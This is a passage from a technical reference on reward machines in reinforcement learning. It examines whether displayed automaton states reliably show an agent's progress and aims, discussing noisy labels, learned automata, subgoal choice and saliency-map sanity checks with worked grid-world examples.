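Live tracking also gives a value to every part of a rule. If an agent must collect keys A and B and has only A so far, "eventually key A" is true, while "eventually key B" and the combined rule are open. The 2026 paper proposes using these values as the internal state of a reward machine, for example to reward an agent for completing a task in a new way. It leaves training agents this way to future work.

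### Active rules and the agent's aims

An active rule, like an open subgoal, may be weak evidence of the agent's aim. A rule is active only if the run eventually fulfils it, but the agent may do so by accident or only after doing something else first. In the coffee run where the agent reached the office at step 7 and the coffee at step 11, "eventually coffee" is active from the first step, including all seven steps of the walk to the office. The status can also fail to reflect a real attempt. If an agent heads straight for a door and runs out of time one cell short of it, "eventually open the door" is violated at every step.

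Several rules can also be active at once. In a Treasure Hunt run that ends at the chest, the rules for the key, the door and the chest are all active at the start, so a reader cannot tell from them what the agent is pursuing first.

In one example in the 2023 paper, a hypothetical self-driving car moves to the left lane and slows down at the same moment in three trips. The statuses of its 20 "always" rules suggest a different reason for these actions in each trip: an upcoming left turn on the way to a petrol station, a construction zone, and another vehicle that is too close. In the first trip, the method did not have to work out the car's intention from its behaviour, because the trace already included the event label "want-turn-left".

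In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a version of VPT further trained to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a task that starts with chopping wood. They placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and kept it from moving. In about 30% of runs, the agent punched the villager to death, apparently because it mistook the villager for a tree trunk. If the agent collected wood later in such a run, the rule "eventually collect wood" would be active throughout the attack, just as it would be if the agent were chopping a real tree, so the status would not alert an observer to the mistake.

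Brindise and Langbort treat the agent as a "black box" with an unknown policy. They call their method a "post-hoc diagnostic" and do not claim that it identifies the agent's aims. For reinforcement learning, they suggest that the agent's internal value estimates, such as those from Q-learning, could bring its intentions into the analysis. In *What are my options?*, Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) instead use value estimates to find several different routes that are nearly as good as the best one, so that a person can choose between them.

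## When the displayed state is wrong or has no clear meaning

The first of the five premises, that the displayed state is correct and has a name the reader understands, does not always hold. The state can be wrong because the labelling function falsely detected an event or missed one. An automaton learned from data may also have states with no clear meaning, because nobody chose what they stand for.

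### How long one false label lasts

A false label moves the automaton just as a true one does. Consider the agent on the coffee map that walks to the office first, then to the coffee and back to the office. Suppose the labelling function wrongly reports "coffee" at step 2, the policy does not receive the automaton state, and the run continues after the automaton reaches "done". The agent then makes the same 15 moves as it would have without the error, but the display is wrong at 13 of them.

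| Steps | What the agent does | Correct state | Displayed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sets off | fetch the coffee | fetch the coffee |
| 2–6 | walks towards the office | fetch the coffee | deliver the coffee |
| 7–10 | reaches the office, walks towards the coffee | fetch the coffee | done |
| 11–14 | picks up the coffee, walks back | deliver the coffee | done |
| 15 | reaches the office | done | done |

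If the software uses the automaton to end the run, it stops the run at step 7 and rewards a delivery that never happened. If the policy takes the automaton's state as an input, the error can also change what the agent does.

The error from a missed label can last just as long. If the labelling function misses the coffee at step 3 of the direct seven-step run, the display shows "fetch the coffee" for the rest of the run, even when the agent arrives at the office carrying it.

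Some errors are temporary. A false "coffee" at step 1 of the direct run makes the display wrong for only two steps, because the agent actually picks up the coffee at step 3. In the *ARM-FM* machine for DoorKey, one correct "no longer holds the key" undoes a false "holds the key". The automaton for the coffee task has no transition that undoes a false "coffee".

Even a low error rate adds up over a long run. If each step has an independent probability $p$ of a false label, the chance of at least one in $n$ steps is

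$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$, this is about 7% for seven steps, 39% for 50 steps and 99% for 500. Real errors are often not independent. An image model that mistakes a brown bin for a coffee machine may do so every time the agent passes the bin.

*RM-VLM* measured the effect in GeoGrid, an 8 × 8 grid containing six coloured shapes. In one task, the agent had to visit all six, with red objects before blue ones and blue before green. Randomly flipping each event label with a probability of 0.5%, 2% or 5% led to a wrong automaton state in 15%, 46% and 75% of runs, respectively. With five labels per step, even the lowest rate gives about a 2.5% chance of an error at each step. A display of the current state would not reveal these errors, because it would show a state name in the same way whether or not that state was correct.

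### Reading events from images

The main purpose of *RM-VLM* is to avoid writing a labelling function by hand. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, answers a yes-or-no question about each event, such as whether a drawer is open. *RM-VLM* then trains a smaller network on these answers to label the images while the agent is running.

They compared the vision-language model's answers with the truth in GeoGrid and in OGBench-Scene, where a simulated robot arm handles a drawer, a window and a cube:

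| Event | Images where it is true | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that are right | True cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, all five events | 6.3% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| Agent is on a circle | 4.3% | 99.4% | 88.5% | 98.7% |
| OGBench-Scene, all five events | 38.3% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 85.3% |
| Cube is in the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drawer is open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
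| Window is fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 42.8% | 40.3% |

Accuracy can be misleading when an event is rare. The model was right about circles 99.4% of the time, but about one in nine of its "yes" answers was false, and a false "yes" can advance the automaton. For the window, the model did worse than a rule that always answers "no", which would have been right for 63.9% of images.

The smaller network removed almost all the errors in GeoGrid, but was right about the window only 58.3% of the time. In a third environment, a 3D room where the agent picks up boxes and balls, the network detected 98.8% of pickups, and 99.1% of the pickups it reported were real.

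A reader can also misunderstand a correct label. The window event occurs only when the window is *fully* open, so a reader who sees "open the window" beside a half-open window may think the display is wrong.

A yes-or-no label does not show how reliable it is. A display could show the measured error rate beside each event, but measuring that rate requires correct labels for a sample of images.

### A probability for each state

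One remedy is to keep a probability for every automaton state instead of choosing a single state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) showed that simpler ways of handling noisy labels have pitfalls and compared several alternatives, including this method. Parac and colleagues use it in their work on noisy labels.

Their example is an office map with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The coffee sensor detects 99% of real coffee machines and correctly stays silent at 99% of other cells. Suppose it reports coffee. Before the report, the chance of being at a coffee machine was 2 in 108, so Bayes' rule gives

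$$P(\text{coffee} \mid \text{detected}) = \frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

About a third of this sensor's detections are therefore false alarms, because far more cells lack coffee than contain it.

The software then updates the probabilities of the automaton states. Write $b_t(u)$ for the probability of state $u$ after step $t$, and $P_t(u \to u')$ for the probability that the events at the next step move the automaton from $u$ to $u'$. The new probability of $u'$ adds up every way of getting there:

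$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u \in U} b_t(u)\, P_t(u \to u')$$

The agent was almost certainly in "fetch the coffee" before the detection. Afterwards, that state had a probability of 35% and "deliver the coffee" had 65%. Readers can see this uncertainty if the display gives both probabilities, but not if it names only the more likely state.

The probabilities can be wrong, however. If the agent pushes against a wall and stays in the same cell, the sensor reports coffee again, and the software treats each report as new evidence. The probability of "deliver the coffee" rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%, although the repeated reports contain no new information. Parac and colleagues found that this had little practical effect in their experiments. It matters more for a reader, because someone who sees 96% would reasonably trust the state. The 2024 work on noisy environments addressed the problem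 by training a recurrent network to estimate the state, but that training requires correct labels.

*RM-VLM* makes the probabilities more accurate by accounting for which events can occur together. In GeoGrid, every object has both a colour and a shape. Suppose the task is to reach a red object, and the image model reports "red" but no shape. Ordinary tracking would mark the task complete. In the paper's example, where the image model detects 90% of true events and wrongly reports 5% of absent ones, the updated probability that the agent has reached a red object is 6%. If the model reports both "red" and "circle", the probability is 84%.

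This helped most where the labels were poor. When the robot had to open both the drawer and the window, its success rate was 59% with ordinary tracking and 98% with the full method, which also adds automaton states for conditions such as "unlocked". When it had to close and lock them, the rates were 16% and 53%, compared with 97% when the labels were correct. Task success is only indirect evidence of how often the most likely state was the true one.

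The method also needs a reasonable estimate of the labelling error rates. In the GeoGrid task with 5% of labels flipped, the agent succeeded in 52% of runs when the assumed rate was correct. When the assumed rate was twice the true rate, the probabilities became too spread out to learn from, and the agent never succeeded.

### Learning the machine from noisy labels

False labels cause a further problem when software also has to learn the reward machine, because a machine that fits every recorded run will fit the sensor errors too. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, introduced a method called Prob-IRM to deal with this and tested it on grid worlds. The 2026 paper by Parac and colleagues replaces its tables of values with neural networks and extends the method to continuous environments. It works as follows:

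1. The agent acts using the current machine, and the software records a probability for each event at each step.
2. When a run ends, the software compares the state probabilities with the actual outcome. The method assumes that success or failure is known for certain.
3. If the two disagree too much on average, the software draws ten definite traces from each uncertain one. An event with a probability of 65% appears in about 65% of the draws.
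4. A logic-based learner looks for the machine with the lowest total cost. Larger machines cost more, and so does each trace that the machine fails to explain, with common traces costing more than rare ones. The learner can therefore dismiss a rare trace as noise.
5. The software trains a new policy, which receives the state probabilities as an input.

The researchers tested Prob-IRM on three office tasks: delivering coffee, delivering coffee and mail, and visiting four places in order. They used five sets of ten random maps and set the probability that a detection was correct to 100%, 90% or 80%. In the main tests, noise affected only the sensors for the first events the agent needed.

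Prob-IRM solved both delivery tasks at all three levels and did about as well as an agent with a hand-written machine. It also solved the four-place task at 100% and 90%, but did worse at 80% because of one difficult set of maps. The method from *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, which assumes correct labels, did well without noise but much worse with it. Prob-IRM solved three further tasks that required the agent to touch moving coloured balls.

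With sensors that were right 80% of the time, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places, worse with four and much worse with five. At that accuracy, five detections are all right only about a third of the time, so the learner sees few examples without errors.

The best machine for training may not be the best one for explaining the task. When the sensors for coffee, the office and the decorations were all noisy, Prob-IRM, which learns its machine, did better than the agent with the correct, hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, a small chance of a false "coffee" and "office" at every step gradually raised the probability of "done", so the software could end the run too early. The structure of the learned machine slowed this build-up.

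The software calculates the state probabilities on the assumption that the machine is correct, so a state's probability can be close to 1 even when the machine misdescribes the task.

### States that merge different situations

A learned automaton usually comes with numbered states, and the numbers have no meaning of their own, so a person or a language model has to interpret the states. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* points out that swapping the numbers of the three intermediate states in the four-place task would not change what the automaton does. The paper's method fixes the order to make the search faster. It also learns a new automaton whenever a run contradicts the current one, so a name someone gave $u_1$ may not suit $u_1$ in the next version.

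If the events have readable names, a person can often name a state from the transitions around it. For example, a state entered on "coffee" and left on "office" could be called "carrying coffee". This works only if the automaton separates the stages that matter to the reader, and software that looks for the smallest automaton may merge those stages.

Parac and colleagues give an example in which the agent can reach the office only after visiting the coffee machine. The smallest reward automaton that fits therefore has a single transition, from the start to "done" on the event "office", and it gives the right reward for every possible run. But someone would probably name its only unfinished state "go to the office", and the display would show this while the agent was still on its way to the coffee machine. A person would want separate states for getting coffee and going to the office.

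A badly chosen event can cause the same problem. The subgoal automata paper describes adding a hypothetical event that means "goal achieved" to the ordinary coffee task. The smallest automaton would then depend only on that event, not on coffee or office. It would fit all the data, but its one unfinished state wouldn't show the agent's progress.

The learner overgeneralises in both cases because its data contain only runs that can happen. To avoid this, it would need information that some runs, such as reaching the office without coffee, are impossible and not just missing from the data. DeepSynth can instead produce an automaton that is too large, as it did for the wood-gathering task. The stages in an automaton may not be the ones a reader would choose, whether it is the smallest possible or larger.

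A person can sometimes stop software from merging states that should stay separate. *Human in the Loop* (2017) describes software that builds an automaton by starting with many states and merging those that appear equivalent. In one example with 1,000 recorded sequences, the software made two merges with an evidence score of zero and produced the wrong automaton. In the interactive version, an expert could see the low scores and intervene, which led to the correct automaton. A display of the finished automaton would not show which merges had little support.

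Prob-IRM can also leave out a valid route because it balances the machine's size against its fit to the data. In an example constructed by Parac and colleagues, the agent completes the task by visiting either A or B. Adding a second transition carries a penalty of 6, but ignoring the B runs carries a penalty of only 5 when A and B are equally common, so the learner keeps a machine that accepts only A. If B becomes more common, it switches to one that accepts only B. A reader would see the displayed task change from "go to A" to "go to B" although the real task stayed the same. The researchers consider endless switching unlikely in practice, since each switch eventually needs far more new runs than the last.

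Language models can name an automaton's states, but the names may be poor even when the automaton is correct. When a language model wrote both the events and the machines for *RM-VLM*, 114 of 120 machines were equivalent to those written by experts. The test compared the sequences of events that each machine accepts, and the states were identified only by number, so it could not have assessed state descriptions such as those in *ARM-FM*.

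### When the events are learned too

Naming becomes harder still if the software also learns the events. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) describes software that trains a neural network to turn each observation into probabilities over a fixed number of symbols. The software also learns how each symbol changes the automaton state and what reward goes with each state, and it adjusts all three parts together to predict the rewards the agent received. The policy takes the resulting state probabilities as an input.

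The paper describes the method as "far more explainable" than ordinary deep reinforcement learning because an automaton is finite and compact. But its experiments measured reward, not whether people could understand the automaton. Agents had to visit items on a grid, sometimes in order or while avoiding other items, and those using the method generally earned more reward than those using recurrent networks.

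Predicting rewards does not give the symbols recognisable meanings. Swapping symbols 1 and 2 throughout the model would leave every prediction unchanged. If two items always have the same effect on reward, the model could use one symbol for both and predict reward just as well. Before naming any of the states, someone would have to look at the observations that produce each symbol, propose a name for it and check that name against new observations.

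The number of states is also uncertain. Dewidar and Umili tried automata with 5 and 30 states and obtained almost the same rewards. The larger automaton might use several states for one stage of the task or leave some unused, and the reward curves cannot show which. They also gave the software the true number of symbols, five, which they acknowledge would often be unknown in practice.

In the office example, the state probabilities of 65% and 35% reflect doubt about whether a named event happened. In a fully learned machine, the transitions are also probabilities, so a similar split may arise even when the symbol is certain. A temperature setting can push the probabilities towards 0 or 1 and make the model behave more like an ordinary automaton. The display would then look more definite, but the states would be no easier to name.

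## Which subgoal the agent is pursuing

The second premise is that the automaton state identifies a single subgoal. This is true of both unfinished states in the coffee task, but many tasks give the agent a choice of subgoals. An open subgoal is an event that would advance the task from the current automaton state. The pursued subgoal is the event, if any, that the policy's current actions are directed at. The automaton state determines which subgoals are open, but which of them the agent pursues depends on the policy and on where the agent is.

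### Coffee and mail in either order

Suppose the agent on the coffee map must bring both coffee and mail to the office, and the mail is at (2,−4). The automaton now needs four unfinished states: "fetch the coffee and the mail", "fetch the mail", "fetch the coffee" and "deliver both". From the start at (2,1), the coffee is three steps away and the mail is five.

| Order | Steps to first item | Steps to second item | Steps to office | Total |
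|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, mail, office | 3 | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| Mail, coffee, office | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 |

An efficient agent gets the mail first, even though it starts nearer the coffee, because the coffee is closer to the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at the end is worth 0.23 at the start if the agent gets the mail first and 0.19 if it gets the coffee first. The automaton starts in the state "fetch the coffee and the mail" either way, so a viewer has to guess which item the agent will get first, and would be wrong to assume it's the nearer one.

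The best order also depends on the starting cell. Write $d_c$ and $d_m$ for the distances from that cell to the coffee and the mail. The two totals are $d_c + 14$ and $d_m + 10$, so getting the mail first is shorter when

$$d_m - d_c < 4$$

At (2,1) the difference is 2. At (0,1) it is 6, so the agent should get the coffee first. At (1,1) it is 4 and both orders take 16 steps, so even someone who knows that the agent is optimal can't tell which item it will fetch first.

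Only one of the four unfinished states has more than one open subgoal, but the efficient agent spends the first third of its run in that state. The problem is worse with longer lists of subgoals. If the agent has to collect four packages in any order before going to the office, it still has at least two packages to collect in 11 of the 16 unfinished states.

Tasks like these are common, partly because reward machines express them well. Toro Icarte and colleagues used ten Minecraft-like tasks from earlier work that had fixed the order of every step. They removed the unnecessary orderings, and six of the ten tasks then let the agent choose what to do first at some point. With the fixed sequences, it would have been easier to read the current subgoal from the machine's state.

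### A policy that names its next subtask

Han, Dastani and Wang (2024), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*, make this objection with the same task on a different map. They point out that an automaton for coffee and mail represents both orders of the subgoals but does not show which one the agent will follow to finish in fewer steps.

Their own method uses a hierarchical policy and no automaton. The designer supplies a list of subtasks, such as coffee, mail and office, and a labelling function that detects when the agent completes one. The agent has to learn which subtasks matter and in what order. At each step $t$, it applies two rules:

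$$p_t = \pi_h(s_t, p^*_t) \qquad a_t = \pi_l(s_t, p_t)$$

The upper level, $\pi_h$, takes the situation $s_t$ and the ordered list $p^*_t$ of subtasks completed so far, and chooses a subtask $p_t$. The lower level, $\pi_l$, takes the situation and that subtask, and chooses an action. In training, the lower level receives a reward of 1 for completing its assigned subtask and 0 otherwise, while the upper level learns from the environment's reward. Both levels choose again at every step, so the upper level can switch subtasks when the agent is halfway to the mail. Toro Icarte and colleagues' hierarchical design does not allow this.

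Han and colleagues build an explanation of the agent's behaviour from three parts:

- *What has happened* is the list of completed subtasks.
- *The current subtask* is the upper level's choice, $p_t$. If $p_t$ is coffee, the explanation of the present action is that the agent is trying to get coffee.
- *The expected plan* comes from a tree in which the software records every sequence of subtasks completed during training, with the rewards. The software searches the branch below the current subtask for the shortest sequence that has earned a reward. If the agent has completed nothing and has chosen coffee, the plan is mail and then office.

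An automaton state gives roughly the first part but lacks the second. The third is less closely tied to the policy, because the search looks for the fewest remaining subtasks without checking what the upper level would choose later. This makes no difference with coffee and mail, since only one item remains after the first. With four packages, however, six orders are equally short once the agent has chosen the first package, so the agent may not follow the displayed plan.

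Han and colleagues demonstrated the explanation by starting a trained agent from two positions. From one, the upper level chose coffee, and the plan expected next was mail and then office. From the other, it chose mail, and the plan expected next was coffee and then office. Both times, the order was the shorter one from that position. A reward machine would have been in the same initial state in both cases.

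This demonstration used one map and no user study, and the paper doesn't report how often the agent completed the chosen subtask next. The main experiments measured learning speed in eight environments, and the method outperformed the other methods in all but the simplest, the plain coffee task. The abstract of the version published in October 2024, *Learning Reward Structure with Subtasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), presents the method only as a way to learn from less experience.

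### Relabelled choices

The way the agent is trained complicates the statement that it "is trying to" complete the current subtask. Each time the agent completes a subtask, the software records that subtask as the upper level's choice for every step since the previous completion, whatever the upper level actually chose. In the paper's example, the agent picks up the coffee at step 9, picks up the mail at step 15 and reaches the office at step 27. The training data then contain "coffee" as the choice for steps 0 to 8, "mail" for steps 9 to 14 and "office" from step 15 on.

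The purpose is to credit the right subgoal. Suppose the upper level chooses the office and the agent happens to pick up coffee on the way. The coffee made the reward possible, but the upper level would otherwise never learn to choose coffee, because the data would contain no example of that choice.

These training records would mislead readers if presented as an account of the agent's aims. If an agent walked four cells towards the mail, turned round during random exploration and stepped on the coffee, it would seem to have been pursuing the coffee from the start. Failed attempts would not appear, because the algorithm discards the steps after the last completed subtask when a run ends.

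The display for a trained agent is better justified because it shows the choice the upper level has just made, which the lower level receives as an input. "The agent is trying to get coffee" then means that the lower level is acting on the instruction "coffee", which is true by design. Whether its moves lead to the coffee depends on how well the lower level has learned.

The relabelling matters more when explaining why the upper level chose coffee. The upper level's value estimates for coffee come from runs in which coffee was the next subtask completed, including those in which the agent was pursuing a different subtask. A high value therefore means that runs went well when coffee was completed next, which is not strictly the same as saying that choosing coffee leads to a good result. The two are equivalent as long as the lower level, when given "coffee", gets coffee in much the same way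 as the agent did in those runs.

### Subgoals reached without being sought

The agent on the original coffee map can easily pick up coffee by accident. A shortest route from (2,1) to the office takes five moves left and two down, in any order, and 12 of the 21 such routes pass through the coffee at (0,0).

An agent that is heading only for the office can therefore produce the same seven-step run as the one at the start of this reference, with the same moves, events and automaton states. The display would show "fetch the coffee" for the first three steps, although the coffee played no part in the agent's choices. The agent also earns the full reward, so these runs would not train it to behave differently. An observer would have to intervene, for example by moving the coffee, to distinguish this agent from one that is pursuing the coffee.

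Han and colleagues saw this in their coffee task. When they switched off the relabelling, the agent learned poorly. They explain that an agent sent to the office was very likely to pick up coffee on the way, so the upper level did not learn to choose coffee. In such a run, a reward machine would be in the "fetch the coffee" state while the upper level's choice was "office", and the upper level's choice would correctly describe what the lower level was doing.

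The hierarchical design from Toro Icarte and colleagues allows fewer such accidents. In "fetch the coffee", the only sub-policy available is the one for coffee, so the upper level cannot choose the office. When the agent needs both coffee and mail, it has a sub-policy for getting the mail first, and stepping on the coffee ends that sub-policy without its bonus. Once fully trained, the sub-policy should therefore take the agent around the coffee, even when walking over it would save steps later. Han and colleagues' lower level gains nothing by avoiding the coffee, because it can still earn its reward for the mail afterwards.

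### Inferring the subgoal of a flat policy

*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) shows how a hierarchical system can separate the pursued subgoal from the other open ones. Its method, GenZ-LTL, first trains a policy on random subgoals, each with one event to reach and a set of events to avoid. Given a new task, it builds the automaton and derives the candidate subgoals from the automaton's current state. It then uses learned value estimates to compare the candidates in the current situation and passes the best one to the policy. A display could list all the candidates as open and mark the selected one as pursued.

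A flat policy has no selected subgoal to display, so an observer has to infer one from the agent's moves. On the map with coffee and mail, an efficient agent starts like this:

| Moves made | Cell | Distance to coffee | Distance to mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2,1) | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | (2,0) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | (2,−1) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | (2,−2) | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | (2,−3) | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | (2,−4) | 6 | 0 |

The first move brings the agent closer to both items, but the second takes it away from the coffee. Someone who is watching the map and assumes that the agent moves efficiently can then tell that it is going for the mail. The automaton stays in "fetch the coffee and the mail" until the fifth move, three moves later.

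At the start, the policy's value estimates would not show which item the agent is pursuing. If the agent has learned them perfectly, moving down from (2,1) is worth 0.23 and moving left is worth 0.19, so it should prefer down. But both moves begin a shortest route to the coffee, and the values don't indicate whether the agent is pursuing the mail. The agent may not even have a subgoal at this point, because a flat policy learns to maximise reward over the whole task, and its training doesn't require it to choose one item before its moves commit it to one.

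### When naming the subgoal costs steps

The more readable design can perform worse. Suppose the task of delivering only coffee has a second coffee machine at (3,1), next to the start. An agent that uses this machine takes one step to get coffee and eight more to reach the office, nine in all. Going through (0,0) takes three steps and then four, seven in all. The hierarchical method from Toro Icarte and colleagues learns the longer route, while a flat policy can learn the shorter one.

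The sub-policy's reward causes this mistake. With a bonus of 1 for getting coffee and a discount factor of 0.9, the machine at (3,1) is worth 1 to the sub-policy and the one at (0,0) is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The walk to the office happens after the sub-policy ends, so it does not affect these values. The upper level cannot correct the mistake, because both machines produce the same event, *coffee*, and there is only one sub-policy for that event. Researchers call such a policy myopic. The display is accurate throughout, because the agent is fetching coffee, even though it goes to the wrong machine.

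Han and colleagues' lower level would make the same mistake, since it too earns its reward as soon as it has coffee. Their relabelling could also make the upper level overestimate the value of choosing "coffee". If an agent on its way to the office passed through (0,0) during training, the software would credit that efficient run to the choice "coffee". But the trained lower level, given "coffee" at (2,1), would turn right and go to the other machine.

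Myopia also explains why the running robot completed fewer laps with the hierarchical method than with replay. With the hierarchical method, the robot learned to run at full speed until each turning point, so it overshot and lost time before it could turn back. The flat policy learned with replay slowed down in advance.

How much performance is lost depends on the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues also designed a task to suit the hierarchical method. The same robot had to run past four markers to a fifth as fast as possible, and running to each marker at full speed is close to the best way of reaching the last one. The hierarchical method did best, reaching the fifth marker in under 90 steps, while replay was unreliable and took 120 in some runs. The bonuses at each marker helped because the task gave its large reward only at the end.

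Researchers have tried to keep explicit subgoals without the myopia. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, change what a sub-policy earns for completing its subtask. The reward depends on the length of the whole run, $K$, compared with the shortest run so far, $K^{\min}$. If the agent receives no other rewards along the way, it is

$$R(K) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K = K^{\min} \\ \gamma^{K - K^{\min} + 1} & \text{if } K > K^{\min} \end{cases}$$

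with a lower limit so that very long runs still earn something. In the example with two coffee machines, the best run takes seven steps. Getting coffee at (3,1) leads to a nine-step run, so it now earns $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ instead of 1. The machine at (0,0) is still worth 0.81, and the sub-policy learns to walk past the nearer one.

Levina and colleagues tested this in a world where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in any order and may need to slow down before one ball to be well placed for the next. With a fixed reward of 1 for each ball, the agents settled on worse policies. The new reward fixed this without noticeably slowing learning. However, the software can only calculate it at the end of a run. The claim that the method finds an optimal solution applies to environments without randomness.

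Their method's notation also distinguishes open subgoals from the one being pursued. Each state has a current objective and an "agenda", the set of subtasks the agent can still do in any order. When coffee and mail are both outstanding, the automaton is in two linked states at once, one with coffee as its objective and one with mail. For each state, the software stores the fewest steps to the end of the task observed so far. On the coffee-and-mail map, these numbers would eventually be 17 for coffee and 15 for mail, so the upper level would choose mail.

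Another remedy is to define narrower subgoals. *Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks* (2024) describes learning a sub-policy for each subproblem and combining these into an optimal solution for any automaton that uses the same subproblems. If each coffee machine is a separate subproblem, a planner can compare $1 + 8$ with $3 + 4$ and choose the machine at (0,0). The display could then show the more specific subgoal "fetch coffee from the machine at (0,0)". But someone first has to identify the machines as separate places, and the agent has to learn a sub-policy for each.

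Other methods give the policy the whole task, and the policy does not output a subgoal. Jackermeier and colleagues tested their method on an instruction to visit a purple or a red zone and then a green one. The policy could visit either purple or red first, but it avoided purple in 95% of cases because it would need to reach green later. It did much better on such tasks than GenZ-LTL, which handles one subgoal at a time. The automaton state alone does not show that red was the better choice, and this policy has no upper level whose choice could be displayed.

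In the latest comparison, neither approach was better in every respect. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) reimplemented six methods in one framework so that differences in code and training would not distort the results. The methods that can take the whole task into account struggled as the number of possible events grew. Those that coped better with many events were myopic and relied on hand-designed, environment-specific rules to reduce what the policy observes.

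## What the agent does between events

The third premise is that the agent works towards the subgoal in the state's name until the next event. Only an event can change the automaton state, so the display stays the same even if the agent is doing something else. This can happen even in the coffee task, where each unfinished state has only one open subgoal.

### Same trace, same states

Take two runs with the same trace, $L_1, \ldots, L_T$. Write $u_t$ and $v_t$ for the automaton states after step $t$ in the first and second run. Both runs start in the initial state, so $u_0 = v_0$. If the states match after step $t$, then

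$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, L_{t+1}) = \delta_u(v_t, L_{t+1}) = v_{t+1}$$

so they also match after step $t+1$. By induction, they match at every step. The agent's actions do not appear in the proof.

In the direct coffee run, the agent moves left, left, down, left, left, left, down. Another agent could move down, left, left, down, left, left, left and still pick up the coffee at step 3 and enter the office at step 7. The two agents move differently at four of the seven steps, but the display is identical throughout. There are three shortest routes to the coffee and four from there to the office, so 12 sequences of moves produce this trace.

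An agent that picks one of the four directions at random at every step will sometimes produce this trace too, with probability $12/4^7$, or about one run in 1,365. During that run, the display would look the same as it does for a trained agent. But a trained agent that always takes a shortest route through the coffee produces such a trace every time. An observer who records the timing of events over many runs can therefore learn something about the policy that the current state does not show.

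Trained agents can also behave differently from each other in the same automaton state. For example, Toro Icarte and colleagues' running robot approached its turning points at full speed or more slowly, depending on the learning method.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) work in the opposite direction, inferring a reward machine from an agent's behaviour. They assume that the policy depends only on the current situation and the automaton state. If the agent's action probabilities in the same situation differ after two histories, those histories must have led to different automaton states. The assumption also means that an agent that returns to a cell in the same automaton state has the same action probabilities as before. It doesn't mean that the agent heads for the coffee, since the random agent satisfies it too. An agent with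 its own memory may not satisfy it.

The two runs can also differ in length. Shehab and colleagues call a task duration-insensitive if repeating the label that just brought the machine to a state leaves the machine in that state. The coffee task has this property, so extra steps without events don't change the order of the states. An 11-step run with a detour passes through the same three states as the seven-step run.

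### A comparison with saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

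Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM barely did. These looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without a trained model. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data so that a network could only memorise the answers. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

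In the same test on a reward machine, replacing the policy's weights with random numbers would not change the display as long as the trace stayed the same. Adebayo and colleagues point out that every explanation method has "invariances", changes to the data or the model that don't affect its output. They recommend rejecting a method if its invariances conflict with the purpose of the explanation. The reward machine's state does not depend on the policy, which is an advantage for tracking a task, because the agent has the coffee regardless of how it came to pick it up, but a serious defect for explaining the policy.

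The comparison has limits. A failing saliency method gives nearly the same map of the same image for a trained network and a random one, but randomising a policy's weights normally changes the agent's moves and so the trace. For example, a random agent picks up the coffee at step 3 in only three of 64 runs. The display therefore depends on the policy indirectly, through the events.

The saliency results also depend on the test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided BackProp passed the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer.

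Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran the weight test on reinforcement-learning agents playing four Atari games in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They compared five methods that make saliency maps by altering parts of the screen and measuring how the network's output changes. Most of the maps depended on the learned weights, but those from Noise Sensitivity changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which most directly affects the agent's choice. Noise Sensitivity considered the values of all possible actions. When the researchers measured only the effect on the chosen action, its maps became much more sensitive to the weights. A similar fix isn't possible for an automaton state, because the software doesn't use the network to calculate it.

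*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many kinds of explanation method can produce plausible results for random networks, and recommends comparing every finding with the result for a randomised network. *Position* (2026) makes a similar point about saliency maps and about sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features. For a reward machine, the natural comparison is with a random policy in the same environment. If the trained agent spends as long in the "fetch the coffee" state as the random one does, displaying that state gives no reason to think the agent is heading for the coffee.

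### What a detour costs

Training could still make the agent go straight to the coffee, because a later reward is worth less. The strength of this effect depends on the discount factor. The table shows how much a reward of 1 for the final move is worth at the start.

| Discount factor | 7-step run | 11-step run | Lost by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.349 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.904 | 4% |
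| 1 (no discounting) | 1 | 1 | nothing |

(Some papers also discount for the first step. With a factor of 0.99, the two runs are then worth 0.932 and 0.895, and the detour still costs 4%.)

Wasting $k$ steps multiplies the value by $\gamma^k$. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent has to waste 69 steps to halve the value. Without discounting, wasted steps don't reduce the value, provided the agent delivers the coffee before the run ends.

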